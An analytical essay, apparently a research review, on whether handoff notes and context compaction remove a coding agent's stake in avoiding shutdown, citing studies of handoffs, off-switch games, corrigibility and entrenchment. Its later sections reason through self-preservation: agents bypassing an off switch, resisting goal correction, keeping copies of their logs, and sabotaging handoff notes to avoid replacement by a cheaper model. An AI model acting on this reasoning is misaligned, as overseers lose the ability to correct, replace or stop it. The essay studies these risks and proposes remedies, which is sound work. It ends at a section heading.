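A handoff by notes sets back the agent's goal only if the notes are worse than the record the original agent would have continued with. Suppose the repair agent's transcript is nearly full at six o'clock, and the harness would compact it at a quarter past six anyway. A successor that receives the same summary at six is about as likely to finish the job as the original would have been. The lost-state term in the stake formula, r(a − b), is then close to zero, even though the summary leaves out a great deal.

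Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked better from a fresh start than by continuing. The model began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit the engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this because it didn't give the agent a fresh context, so the harness had to use resets. Resets made the harness slower and more complicated, and they worked only if the handoff contained enough for the next agent to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the habit, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction.

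For Sonnet 4.5 in that harness, b was apparently higher than a, so an instance near its limit had a negative stake in continuing. The account gives no success rates for this comparison. The change from one model to the next also shows that such findings can go out of date quickly.

### Four kinds of record for an interrupted coding agent

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent and varied what its successor received. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in public software projects, with hidden tests to check whether each fix works. The original agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model.

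They stopped each run at up to three moments: after the agent's first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after the first edit it made in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the last of these, which gave 181 interruption points in total. At each point they froze the files and started four successors, each with the same files and the original task but a different record:

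- Files only: no record of what the original agent did.
- Raw record: the log of its commands, results, edits and messages.
- Summary: free-form notes that Qwen wrote from the log.
- Structured notes: a form with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test result, remaining doubts and what the successor might need to undo.

The instructions told every successor to treat any record as history and check it against the files. KC and Budathoki ran the whole experiment with three successor models: Qwen itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a working repair, followed by the median number of events. An event is an action by the model or a reply from one of its tools.

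| What the successor received | Qwen to Qwen | Qwen to Gemma | Qwen to Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Raw record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

The records saved effort more reliably than they improved results. Every kind of record reduced the number of events for every successor, and the reduction persisted when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen-to-Qwen handoffs three times each. The raw record also raised the success rate significantly for all three models, but the notes did so only for Devstral.

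Qwen's own runs from start to finish took a median of 107 events. A Qwen successor with only the files took 99, so it typically did almost as much work as if it had started over. In the stake formula, most of this loss belongs in k, the term for delay and relearning.

Notes gave the successor far less to read at the start than the raw record, but they didn't always reduce the total. The first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the raw record and about 10,000 with either kind of notes. Over the whole job, a Qwen successor read a median of 811,000 tokens with the raw record, 602,000 with the summary and 1.63 million with only the files. Gemma and Devstral took more steps with notes and read more than with the raw record. The increase was slight for Gemma, while Devstral went from 1.66 million tokens to 2.3 million.

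The overall success rates combine finished and unfinished work, which had very different results. At 61 of the 181 interruption points, the files already contained a working repair, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Qwen successors succeeded 88.5% of the time with files only and 95.1% with structured notes. The 110 points where the repair was still incomplete are closer to the repair agent's situation. Qwen succeeded at 23.6% of them with files only, 27.3% with the raw record and 28.2% with the summary, a difference of at most five tasks. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them.

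Records helped most after a failed test. At the 31 points where the original agent had just reacted to a failed test, Qwen's success rate was 35.5% with files only, 48.4% with the raw record and 45.2% with either kind of notes. The files show that the code has changed, but not which test failed or what the agent concluded from it. The repair agent's two failed date fixes are the same kind of information.

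In individual tasks, structured notes sometimes failed and sometimes worked better than the raw record. In one task, only the successor with the raw record succeeded, apparently because the exact sequence of steps mattered. In another, only the structured notes led to a repair. They named the fault, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial fix. In a third, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. The successor using them failed, while those using the raw record and the summary succeeded. Each of these was a single run, so some of the differences may be luck.

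KC and Budathoki didn't include an uninterrupted control, reporting how often the original agent would have succeeded if it had continued from the same points. Their results therefore give b for four kinds of handoff but don't give a. If the original would have solved 60% of the tasks, even a handoff with the raw record lowers the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. If it would have solved 50%, a successor with the raw record does better than the original. The study shows that notes are better than nothing and nearly as good as the full log, but it doesn't measure how much replacing an agent reduces the chance that its goal is achieved.

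The raw record also differs slightly from an exact transcript. The successor reads it as a report on a previous agent's work, and *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that converting an agent's messages to text and back can change the tokens and drop earlier reasoning. An exact restoration might therefore do better than 52.5%.

### Progress in the files and progress in the transcript

For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times on each candidate task and kept 200 that it solved every time. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Twelve models then each compressed the record to a tenth of its length, and the original agent's model resumed from the same environment with only that summary and its original instructions.

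Average success fell to 56.7%. It was 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 46.0% with summaries by the worst.

The loss depended heavily on the kind of task. In the 79 search tasks, the agent had to find an obscure answer on the web. Nothing it did changed the web, so all its progress was in the transcript. In the 96 SWE-bench coding tasks, its edits stayed in the files. To separate the value of the summary from that of the files, Chen and colleagues also ran successors without any summary. The table gives success rates by how far the original run had got, and the rates with summaries are averages over all twelve models.

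| What the successor had | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, edited files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

In search, a summary raised success by about 27 percentage points at every stage, but success still fell with later handoffs because there was more information to pass on and less time for the successor to find it again. In coding, success rose with later handoffs because more of the work was already in the files. Late in a coding run, the edited files alone raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. Early on, when the agent had changed little, the summary made almost no difference. Across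 all stages, coding successors succeeded 86.9% of the time if the original agent had edited at least one file before it stopped, compared with 53.0% if it had not.

The repair agent's job resembles both kinds of task at different times. On the first day, tracing failures to the date module was something like search, and a successor with only the files would have found no record of the diagnosis. By the second afternoon, half the files were in the new design. The original agent's stake in continuing may be highest just after a discovery and fall once the discovery is in the code, rather than simply growing with the hours it has worked.

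The drop from perfect scores to 56.7% overstates what summaries lose, mainly because of a strict limit on actions. If the successful run took 20 actions and Chen and colleagues stopped it after 15, the successor got exactly 5. Rereading two files could use up almost half of them. More than 90% of the failures in each kind of task came from successors that ran out of actions. The screening runs had no such limit, since each could take a different number of actions and still succeed. A company willing to let the successor work for another hour would count much of this loss as a modest k, but the benchmark scores it as a failure and so as a lower b.

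The screening also adds to the apparent loss. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing three screening runs in a row, and the agent would then fail a fifth of later runs even with its full transcript.

The compression was also unusually severe for such short records. The average coding transcript had 8,800 tokens, which any current model can read in full, and a tenth of an early coding record came to about 230 tokens. A harness that compacts a record of several hundred thousand tokens can keep a much longer summary.

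These problems affect search and coding alike, so the difference between the two is better evidence than the overall drop. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information in each record that the rest of the task would need, about 28 items per task, and check each summary for it. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%.

Omissions and distortions were associated with different problems. Among failed runs, those whose summary omitted an important fact were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented an unsettled guess as a conclusion were more common among runs that ended early, often with a wrong answer, than among runs that used up their actions (57% against 46%). For example, if the repair agent noted that the failures "probably" come from the date module and the summary dropped "probably", the successor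 might never look anywhere else.

### Agents that lose their place

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary does much harm when the agent can look up everything the summary omits. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that keep their data throughout a task, so an agent that has lost a fact can query the app again. Unlike KC and Budathoki, they included a control in which the agent kept its full history.

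The model MiniMax-M3 succeeded 85.7% of the time on 168 tasks when it had its full history. When the harness compacted that history every time it passed about 4,000 tokens, using the summary instructions of an open agent program called OpenClaw, the success rate fell to 71.4%. The rate fell more on hard tasks (from 75.4% to 60.3%) than on easy ones (from 95.6% to 87.7%). There were also more tasks that the agent solved in one run and failed in another.

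Min and colleagues argue that the agents had lost track of where they were in the task. They took runs that were one step from the end, showed the model different versions of the history, and sampled its next action. With the full history, the model ended the task in 66.6% of samples. With a summary limited to 2,000 tokens, it ended the task in only 44.6% and often kept working instead. With only the most recent messages and no summary, it ended the task in 77.2%. The last few messages apparently made it clearer than the summary did that the work was done.

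Min and colleagues also restored the apps to the same state at 590 points where a compaction had occurred, and let the agent continue both with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was more likely to cause an error, by about 11 percentage points, and the agent repeated earlier queries more often on later steps. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of missing information from those of a distorted account of progress or of information the agent had but failed to use.

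Deleting the oldest messages worked surprisingly well. On a separate set of 147 tasks, it matched or slightly beat summaries at limits of 4,000 tokens and above, but did far worse at the tightest limit (42.2% against 72.8%). It also did worse than summaries on the 168 main tasks, at 63.7%. A successor to the repair agent would probably benefit from getting the most recent part of the transcript word for word, along with a summary of the rest.

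Better instructions to the summariser recovered much of the loss. Min and colleagues generated several summaries at the same point in a run and compared how many errors and repeated queries followed each. They then showed a model 12 pairs of better and worse summaries and had it rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 77.1% of the time. Kimi K2.7 Code rose from 46.1% with OpenClaw's instructions to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with full history. The length limit on summaries did not change, so Kimi's lower success rate with OpenClaw's instructions came from what the summaries contained.

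### When short records do no harm

Belcak and colleagues were much more optimistic. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repairs, command-line jobs and web research. Whenever a conversation grew past a set length, the model wrote a brief for itself, and the harness started a new conversation with the original task and the brief. Compared with runs that kept the full history, the success rate changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points. For each model, the success rate fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 settings.

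The results at looser settings are weak evidence, because many tasks were too short to need compaction. On SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 36,000 tokens, the median run had no compactions. A harsher test started a new conversation after every action. The model received the task and its current notes, took one action, read the result, updated the notes and stopped. Every step was therefore a handoff to a fresh context, and the median task never needed more than about 9,000 tokens at once. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 still did as well as it did with its full history, and it did better on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2 to 3 points on each.

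The content of the notes seems to have been important here as well. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked less well, because they tend to give all facts equal weight and overemphasise whatever came up repeatedly. The best notes had little to do with telling the story so far. They contained:

- the original task, word for word or nearly so;
- what the agent was doing and what it planned to do next;
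- the plan, the conditions for calling the task finished, and any facts or file locations that these depended on.

Web research was the weakest area. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia articles, compaction lowered both models' scores by 1.3 to 3.7 points at every setting. Chen and colleagues found a far larger drop for search. The drop here was presumably smaller because the agents had more room to go back to the articles.

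Belcak and colleagues concede that some tasks need the full history. An agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report any one of them will eventually fail if it has only a summary of fixed length. They suggest saving every message to a file that the agent can search. They tested the same idea on seven sets of questions about long documents, where agents looked up passages in files instead of reading the whole text at once. Opus 4.5's success changed by −0.4 to +40 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose in every case.

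For the repair agent, this suggests handing over a page of notes and keeping the complete transcript on disk. The successor wouldn't read the whole transcript, so it wouldn't recompute the original's unspoken caution about certain files, but it could look up exactly what each failed fix had broken.

### The lost-state term in numbers

Min and colleagues compared a full history with a shortened one, as did Belcak and colleagues, so both sets of results estimate a − b. If a successor is certain to take over, a − b is the whole lost-state term. The table uses Belcak and colleagues' harshest condition, a fresh context after every action.

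| Study, tasks and model | Full history (a) | Shortened record (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, apps, Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenClaw's instructions | 0.827 | 0.461 | 0.366 |
| Min and colleagues, apps, MiniMax-M3, OpenClaw's instructions | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.143 |
| Min and colleagues, apps, MiniMax-M3, improved instructions | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.086 |
| Belcak and colleagues, command line, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.033 |
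| Belcak and colleagues, software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.020 |
| Belcak and colleagues, software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.700 | 0.702 | −0.002 |
| Min and colleagues, apps, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved instructions | 0.827 | 0.845 | −0.018 |
| Belcak and colleagues, command line, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.472 | 0.518 | −0.046 |

The lossy handoff in the earlier example had a lost-state term of 0.1, which is well within this range. The term can be several times larger with a poor summary, and too small to measure with good notes and a capable model. The command-line set has only 89 tasks, so a difference of 0.033 is three tasks. The negative values therefore don't establish that short records are better.

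These figures may overstate the loss from a single handoff, because the harness shortened the record repeatedly in most of these runs, while the repair agent's successor would start from one set of notes. They may also understate it, because the tasks were much shorter than two days and had less history to lose. An agent whose own harness would soon have compacted its transcript doesn't have the full-history value of a even without a handoff.

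### The successor's own ability

So far the successor has mostly been the same model as the original. If it is a different model, b depends on its skill as well as on the record. Liu and Qian (2026) measured this in *Reach or Solve?* by giving exactly the same starting point to two successors, both versions of one small model. One had learned by imitating examples, and the other had also had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

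The tasks took place in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooking a piece of meat and putting it on the table. Liu and Qian let each version work until it was two correct actions from success, which happened 115 times on one set of tasks. They then gave each version a copy of the simulated house's state and the history, and allowed it two actions. The version trained only on examples finished 56.5% of the tasks, and the version with reinforcement learning finished 95.7%. It succeeded in every case where the other did, and in 45 more.

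Nothing was missing from these handoffs, so the gap of 39 percentage points comes entirely from a difference in ability. If the company replaced the repair agent with a cheaper model, b might still be well below a even with a perfect copy of the sandbox and transcript. If it used a better model, b might exceed a even with some loss of information. A fresh copy of the same model would have the same ability, so this problem would not arise.

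However, a stronger successor can't always make up for a poor start. Liu and Qian also split 180 travel-planning tasks between the two versions, with one gathering the information and the other taking over just before the final step. With the largest models they tested, the stronger version succeeded 58.9% of the time when it did the whole task, but only 29.4% of the time when it continued from the weaker version's research. The weaker version succeeded 38.9% of the time when it continued from the stronger one's research. If the repair agent has spent two days on a wrong diagnosis, a stronger successor may need to discard part of what it inherits before its greater ability helps much.

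## Reasons to avoid interruption that survive a good handoff

Suppose the harness saves an exact snapshot at six o'clock, the engineer checks that it loads, and a successor with the same weights is ready to continue from where the repair agent stopped. H1 and H2 of the handoff reply are then true. But H3, the claim that the agent's reason to avoid ending disappears, also depends on things that a perfect record can't guarantee, such as whether anyone runs the successor and what the engineer tells it to do.

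### A perfect record that nobody uses

If the company drops the codebase at six and nobody ever opens the snapshot, an agent whose goal is that these tests pass faces an ordinary cancellation, with a stake of 0.9. If its goal is instead to do what the company wants, the stake is zero or slightly negative, because the company no longer wants the tests to pass and further work would only use up its computing budget.

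*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent with the second kind of goal. The agent is a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. It wants whatever benefits the human, who knows whether the action would do so, but the robot itself isn't sure.

Suppose the repair agent thinks there is an 80% chance that finishing the job is worth 10 to the company and a 20% chance that it does damage worth 20, perhaps because another team has started to build on the old behaviour. Its options have these expected values:

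- Carrying on regardless is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the engineer decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops the job only if it would do damage.

Leaving the decision to her is worth 4 more than the next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, this difference is never negative and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or harm. Even if the agent were 99% sure that finishing would help, deferring would be slightly better (9.9 against 9.7).

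This applies only to a stop that carries information. Lightning that hits the server is as likely to interrupt a useful job as a harmful one. If it would end one run in ten, the expected value falls from 4 to 3.6 and the agent learns nothing. An agent that wants what its requester wants therefore has a stake in avoiding crashes but not well-informed cancellations, and a checkpoint deals with crashes by letting the work resume.

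People also stop agents by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. In their model, the advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what the human wants and as the human's choices become more erratic. If the robot is completely sure, deferring is best only if the human never errs. After two days, the repair agent may be very sure about the date module, but that is different from being sure that the company still wants it repaired, and the engineer knows much more about that.

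She knows less than the agent about other things. She might cancel because she thinks the job needs another week, when the agent knows that it needs ten minutes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this kind of gap can give an agent a reason to bypass its off switch even when it wants exactly what a perfectly rational human wants. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what it knows. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

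| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because agreeing would give an average payoff of −1, and a user on version 2.0 should agree, because agreeing would give an average of +2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking, for an average payoff of 1, and asks only about the new code, for an average of 2.5. The expected payoff is then 1.75, the highest they can reach.

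If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring becomes optimal again. Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring, and others in which it defers less because the human knows more. These results show what can happen in a single decision, not how often it happens. Still, they suggest a gap in the handoff reply. The record is written for the successor, but the engineer decides whether there will be one, and she won't read several hundred thousand words. An agent that expects a mistaken cancellation would do well to tell her the one or two facts her decision depends on.

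### A successor with different instructions

If the engineer loads the perfect snapshot into a successor but tells it to delete the date module and make no more repairs, the snapshot only helps the successor delete the module faster.

Good handoff notes can help a replacement instance pursue the same goal. But people often stop an agent because they want to correct it, which means changing its goal, and the same instance may well continue afterward. Notes don't help achieve a goal that people mean to abandon.

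Bostrom argues that an agent's current final goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. If survival for such an agent mainly means that its goal continues, it could be indifferent to replacement by successors that share its goal, and for the same reason it would resist a correction that changed the goal. If a developer tests an agent's attitude to shutdown only by handing its task to identical copies, a calm response is no evidence of how it would respond to correction.

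One might object that this wrongly treats the repair job as a final goal. Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, and he expects agents to change their subgoals routinely as they learn more. A language-model agent gets its task from an instruction. If its final goal is to do what the company asks, it can switch from repairing the module to deleting it when told to and still serve that goal.

This is probably the right description of most everyday corrections. But developers sometimes need to correct the underlying aim, for example if training has produced an agent that wants tests to pass whether or not the software works. Bostrom lists some circumstances in which an agent might accept even a change to its aim. It might want to become a partner that others can trust, or care about other people's preferences concerning its goals, but a perfect handoff record doesn't create either motive.

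*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a corrigible goal as one that gives the agent no incentive to protect the goal from updates. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if the agent's best actions stay the same when an update, sent through a designated channel, might interrupt them. It is recursively corrigible if any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definitions also cover the opposite problem, in which an agent tries to bring about a change of goal, perhaps because the new one would be easier to achieve.

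The recursive condition is relevant to handoffs because the notes an agent writes can shape what its successor tries to do. The repair agent might write "nobody should remove the date module" at the top of its notes and then accept being corrected without complaint. A successor could mistake that line for one of the company's requirements. The engineer can reduce the risk by stating the goal herself and presenting the notes only as information about the work so far.

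### A promise the agent can't check

The agent acts on what it expects to happen, so a handoff it doesn't trust does little to reduce its reason to keep running. Suppose everything will in fact go well and the engineer says so, but the agent thinks there is only a 95% chance that the snapshot will load, a 95% chance that someone will start the successor, and a 95% chance that the company will choose a model as capable as the present one. If the three are independent and any failure ends the repairs, the agent should put the chance that all goes well at about 86%. It would then estimate its stake at about 0.13, although the true stake is zero.

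The doubt about loading the snapshot applies equally to an overnight pause, so it is no special reason to object to a replacement. The doubt about whether the work will resume is harder to dismiss, because a running agent doesn't depend on anyone remembering to start it.

The agent's own past is a poor guide to whether a handoff will work. An instance that began with a handoff can see from its transcript that handoffs sometimes work. But only instances whose handoffs worked can notice this, because a failed handoff leaves no successor to read the record. To judge how reliable the company is, the agent would need a list of all the company's past handoffs, including the failures.

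It would also help here if the successor and the original talked before six, as doctors do at a change of shift, because the original would no longer have to predict whether anyone will resume the work. A very suspicious agent might think she had staged the conversation, but it would then have to explain why the company would go to such trouble to deceive it about repairs the company is paying for. The suspicion makes more sense if she is planning a correction, because the company's interests then conflict with the original goal.

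### Protecting the record

Suppose the successor won't start until Monday, and a cleanup program deletes session logs after 24 hours. The repair agent no longer has much reason to keep its own process running over the weekend, but it does have a reason to prevent the log's deletion, because losing the log would now cause most of the damage that losing the process would have caused before.

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), most of an agent's individual history stays in place when someone changes the underlying model, although the new model may use it differently. An agent whose goal depends on that history could therefore accept new hardware or new weights but still object to someone clearing the folder that holds the history.

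*Eigenism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that act in their own interest. It treats identity as a matter of degree, so a later system can be more or less the same as an earlier one. On this view, a rational AI would welcome upgrades to its abilities but strongly resist updates that erased its distinct memories. Deleting its subagents would be "no longer mere cleanup" if it had let them develop separately for too long.

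The repair agent's reason is narrower, because its only interest in its memories is that they help with the repairs. Once the tests pass or the useful findings are in the code, its goal gives it no reason to care whether anyone keeps the log. The self-interested AI in *Eigenism* would still want to keep its memories after the work was done.

An agent that protects its record might be more troubling than one that protects its running process. An engineer can see a running program and stop it, but a transcript is only text, and an agent could leave copies where nobody would look. However, a stored transcript does nothing until someone runs a model on it, and the company usually wants to keep the record too. The company can easily address this reason for avoiding interruption by making a backup and telling the agent.

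The two differ when the company has a good reason to delete the log. For example, the log might contain customers' invoices that the company has promised to erase within a month. If the company started the successor promptly and asked it to put the important findings into the code and a short set of notes, little in the log would be worth protecting. If the agent expects a correction, its goal may instead give it a reason to keep the log from the successor, because the log would help with work the agent opposes.

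### Would an agent make itself hard to replace?

So far we have assumed that the agent's record is perfect, whoever produced it. But an agent that writes its own notes has some control over how replaceable it is. In *Management Entrenchment*, the economists Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe managers in a similar position, who use their company's money to make themselves costly to replace. They think the idea applies to anyone who values their job. For example, a secretary can keep records in a system that others can't easily work out, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

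In their model, a manager decides how much to invest in a business that he runs better than any likely replacement would. The investment can't be undone. The more he invests, the larger the gap between the company's profits under him and under someone else, and the higher the pay he can demand. He also owns a fraction θ of the company's shares, so he bears that fraction of the cost of a bad investment. He chooses the investment that maximises

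θ × (value of the company) + (1 − θ) × (his pay)

Here the company's value means its value before paying the manager. A made-up example shows how much θ matters. Suppose profits before the cost of investing grow with the square root of the investment, a replacement would earn the company 80% of the profits the manager does, and half of any increase in the gap between those profits goes into the manager's pay. If he owns all the shares, he invests the best amount for the company. If he owns half, he invests 1.2 times that amount. If he owns a tenth, he invests 3.6 times that amount and wastes about four fifths of the value the investment could have added.

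Shleifer and Vishny also explain why such a manager prefers unwritten agreements. A written contract stays with the company when he goes, but if employees or suppliers rely on his personal word, part of the company's business depends on keeping him. Steven Spielberg, for example, threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

The repair agent resembles the manager who owns all the shares. It cares about the whole result and draws no pay. But it could still write poor notes for the sake of the task, if the engineer would then decide to leave it running and it expected to do the job better than its successor. Let g be the chance that she stops it when its notes are good, and b the chance that the successor then finishes. Let g′ and b′ be the same chances when the notes are poor. If the agent's own chance of finishing is a, and we ignore the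 cost of delay, poor notes help the task only if

g′ × (a − b′) < g × (a − b)

With a perfect handoff, b equals a, so the right side is zero. The left side can't be negative, because poor notes don't make the successor better than the original. So poor notes never help in this case, and they do no harm only if the engineer, given poor notes, is certain to leave the agent running. They also can't help if she will stop the agent at six regardless of the notes, because then they only hurt the successor's work.

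The result can change if the successor is a cheaper model. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finishing the task with good notes and a 30% chance with poor ones, while the original agent has a 90% chance. If the engineer replaces the agent nine times out of ten when the notes are good, the overall chance of success is 63%. If she replaces it only three times out of ten when they are poor, the chance is 72%. The agent would then have a reason to sabotage its own handoff, though telling her that the cheaper model isn't good enough might work just as well. A planned correction to the agent's goal gives it a similar reason, because a capable successor wouldn't advance the original goal.

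Training could also give an agent a reason to avoid interruption. If developers reward each run only for what that run finishes, the agent gets no credit when its notes enable a later run to succeed. It might learn to neglect notes, or even to act as though being replaced were a loss. This behavior would come from the reward rather than the task, and developers could correct it by giving the earlier run credit for what the later one achieves.

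Shleifer and Vishny's remedies apply fairly well to AI agents. Companies ration the money that division managers can invest, which limits how far they can entrench themselves. The counterpart for an agent is a harness that saves the full record automatically. Boards can also promise managers generous severance pay, so that they lose less if they lose the job. An agent that wants only a working codebase has no use for money, but a guarantee that someone will finish the repairs has the same effect.

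### When the goal is "that I finish"

The argument so far applies to goals that are not indexical, meaning goals that don't refer to the agent itself. If the agent's goal is instead to finish the repairs itself, better notes may not weaken its reason to avoid interruption at all.

The result depends on what "itself" means. If it means the model weights, any copy counts, even one with an empty transcript. If it means a continuing history, a successor with the exact transcript may count, but one with a page of notes may not. Every handoff fails under only one reading, where "itself" means this particular running process.

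Philosophers disagree about the same question for people. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives. Slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Parfit himself thought that psychological connection and continuity matter, such as memories and intentions that carry over, and that identity doesn't. An agent with a self-referring goal and Parfit's view of the self would lose little if it were restored exactly, and more if only a summary were passed on.

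The instructions alone can't rule out that an agent cares about finishing the task itself. An engineer who writes "you need to fix these tests" presumably doesn't mean that nobody else may fix them. But models learn from text by people who care who finishes a job, and Hao and Ho's experiment showed that training can change what a model takes "I" to mean.

### Continuing as an end in itself

An agent might also come to value running for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how training could produce this. Developers often train a model on a reward that an algorithm has inferred from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People base these choices partly on what they expect to happen next. The algorithm treats their choices as judgments of only the behaviour shown, so it may give a high reward to a step that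 was useful only as a means to something else.

Marklund and colleagues show with a small example that even a slight confusion can be disastrous. An agent moves between three states:

- a waiting state, worth 0 per step;
- a middle state, worth −1 per step, where it can stay as long as it likes;
- a goal state, worth a large amount, which it can reach only through the middle state and which sends it straight back to waiting.

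Suppose the goal state is worth 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward for the middle state is +1, because people rightly saw it as progress. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 1. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

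Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2018 study, in which an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave the agent credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues discuss shutdown only through a hypothetical case. In it, people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward gives the agent some credit for each step toward doing so. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. A handoff could fail in the same way if an agent rewarded for preparing its notes kept improving them and never handed over the task.

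The same mechanism could reward continuing more directly. People comparing two unfinished repairs would sensibly prefer the one where the agent is still working, since a stopped agent won't finish. A reward learned from those choices might credit the agent simply for being active. If getting that credit became one of the agent's goals, handing the task to a successor wouldn't satisfy it, because the successor would be the one working.

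This may not be common. If developers reward a coding agent only when hidden tests pass, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about unfinished work. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems, though they expect a looser version to occur. And a model trained on a reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. The mechanism could plausibly produce an agent that no handoff would satisfy, but nobody has yet demonstrated that training has produced one this way.

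### Minds that accept deletion

Shulman imagined the opposite extreme for whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a particular person's brain in software. Owners could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it freely for short tasks, and delete each copy when its task was done. If a job required learning something first, they could take a new snapshot after the learning, effectively a checkpoint of working state, and copy that instead.

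This works only if the copies don't object. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He gives several reasons why a copy might agree. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking.

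The economist Hanson (2016) develops the second idea in *The Age of Em*. In the society he imagines, most work is done by "spurs", copies of emulations that begin at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour as they experience it. Emulations think of a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death.

If ending is like forgetting, how bad it is depends on what is forgotten. Hanson notes that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. That trade makes sense for an hour of routine work, but it wouldn't for the repair agent, whose two days of work produced a diagnosis that the next instance needs. A perfect record would prevent that loss by preserving what the agent learned.

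An agent can accept deletion and still resist correction, as Shulman's superorganisms show. Their members accept deletion after a limited time partly because new experiences might change their values, and replacing them with fresh copies of one saved state keeps the shared goal fixed. A government could staff an army or a police force with such copies, and Shulman warns that they could make a totalitarian state permanent. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members in a war would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions. It would have almost no stake in the survival of any one copy, but all its members would resist an attempt to change their shared goal.

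Hanson doubts that so much unity is achievable. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that copies' values may drift apart as they adapt to different jobs, and that detecting and removing the differences could be expensive. He thinks contracts could provide most of the benefits. Before making copies, an emulation could agree to the terms of their lives, including when those lives would end.

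An advance agreement doesn't by itself remove a stake in continuing, since the copy may learn something on the job that makes its work more valuable than anyone expected. But the company could at least tell the repair agent on the first morning that a successor will take over at six on the second day. The agent could then record each failed fix as it happened, commit its edits in small pieces and avoid starting a long test run half an hour before the handoff.

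## What models do when stopped with work unfinished

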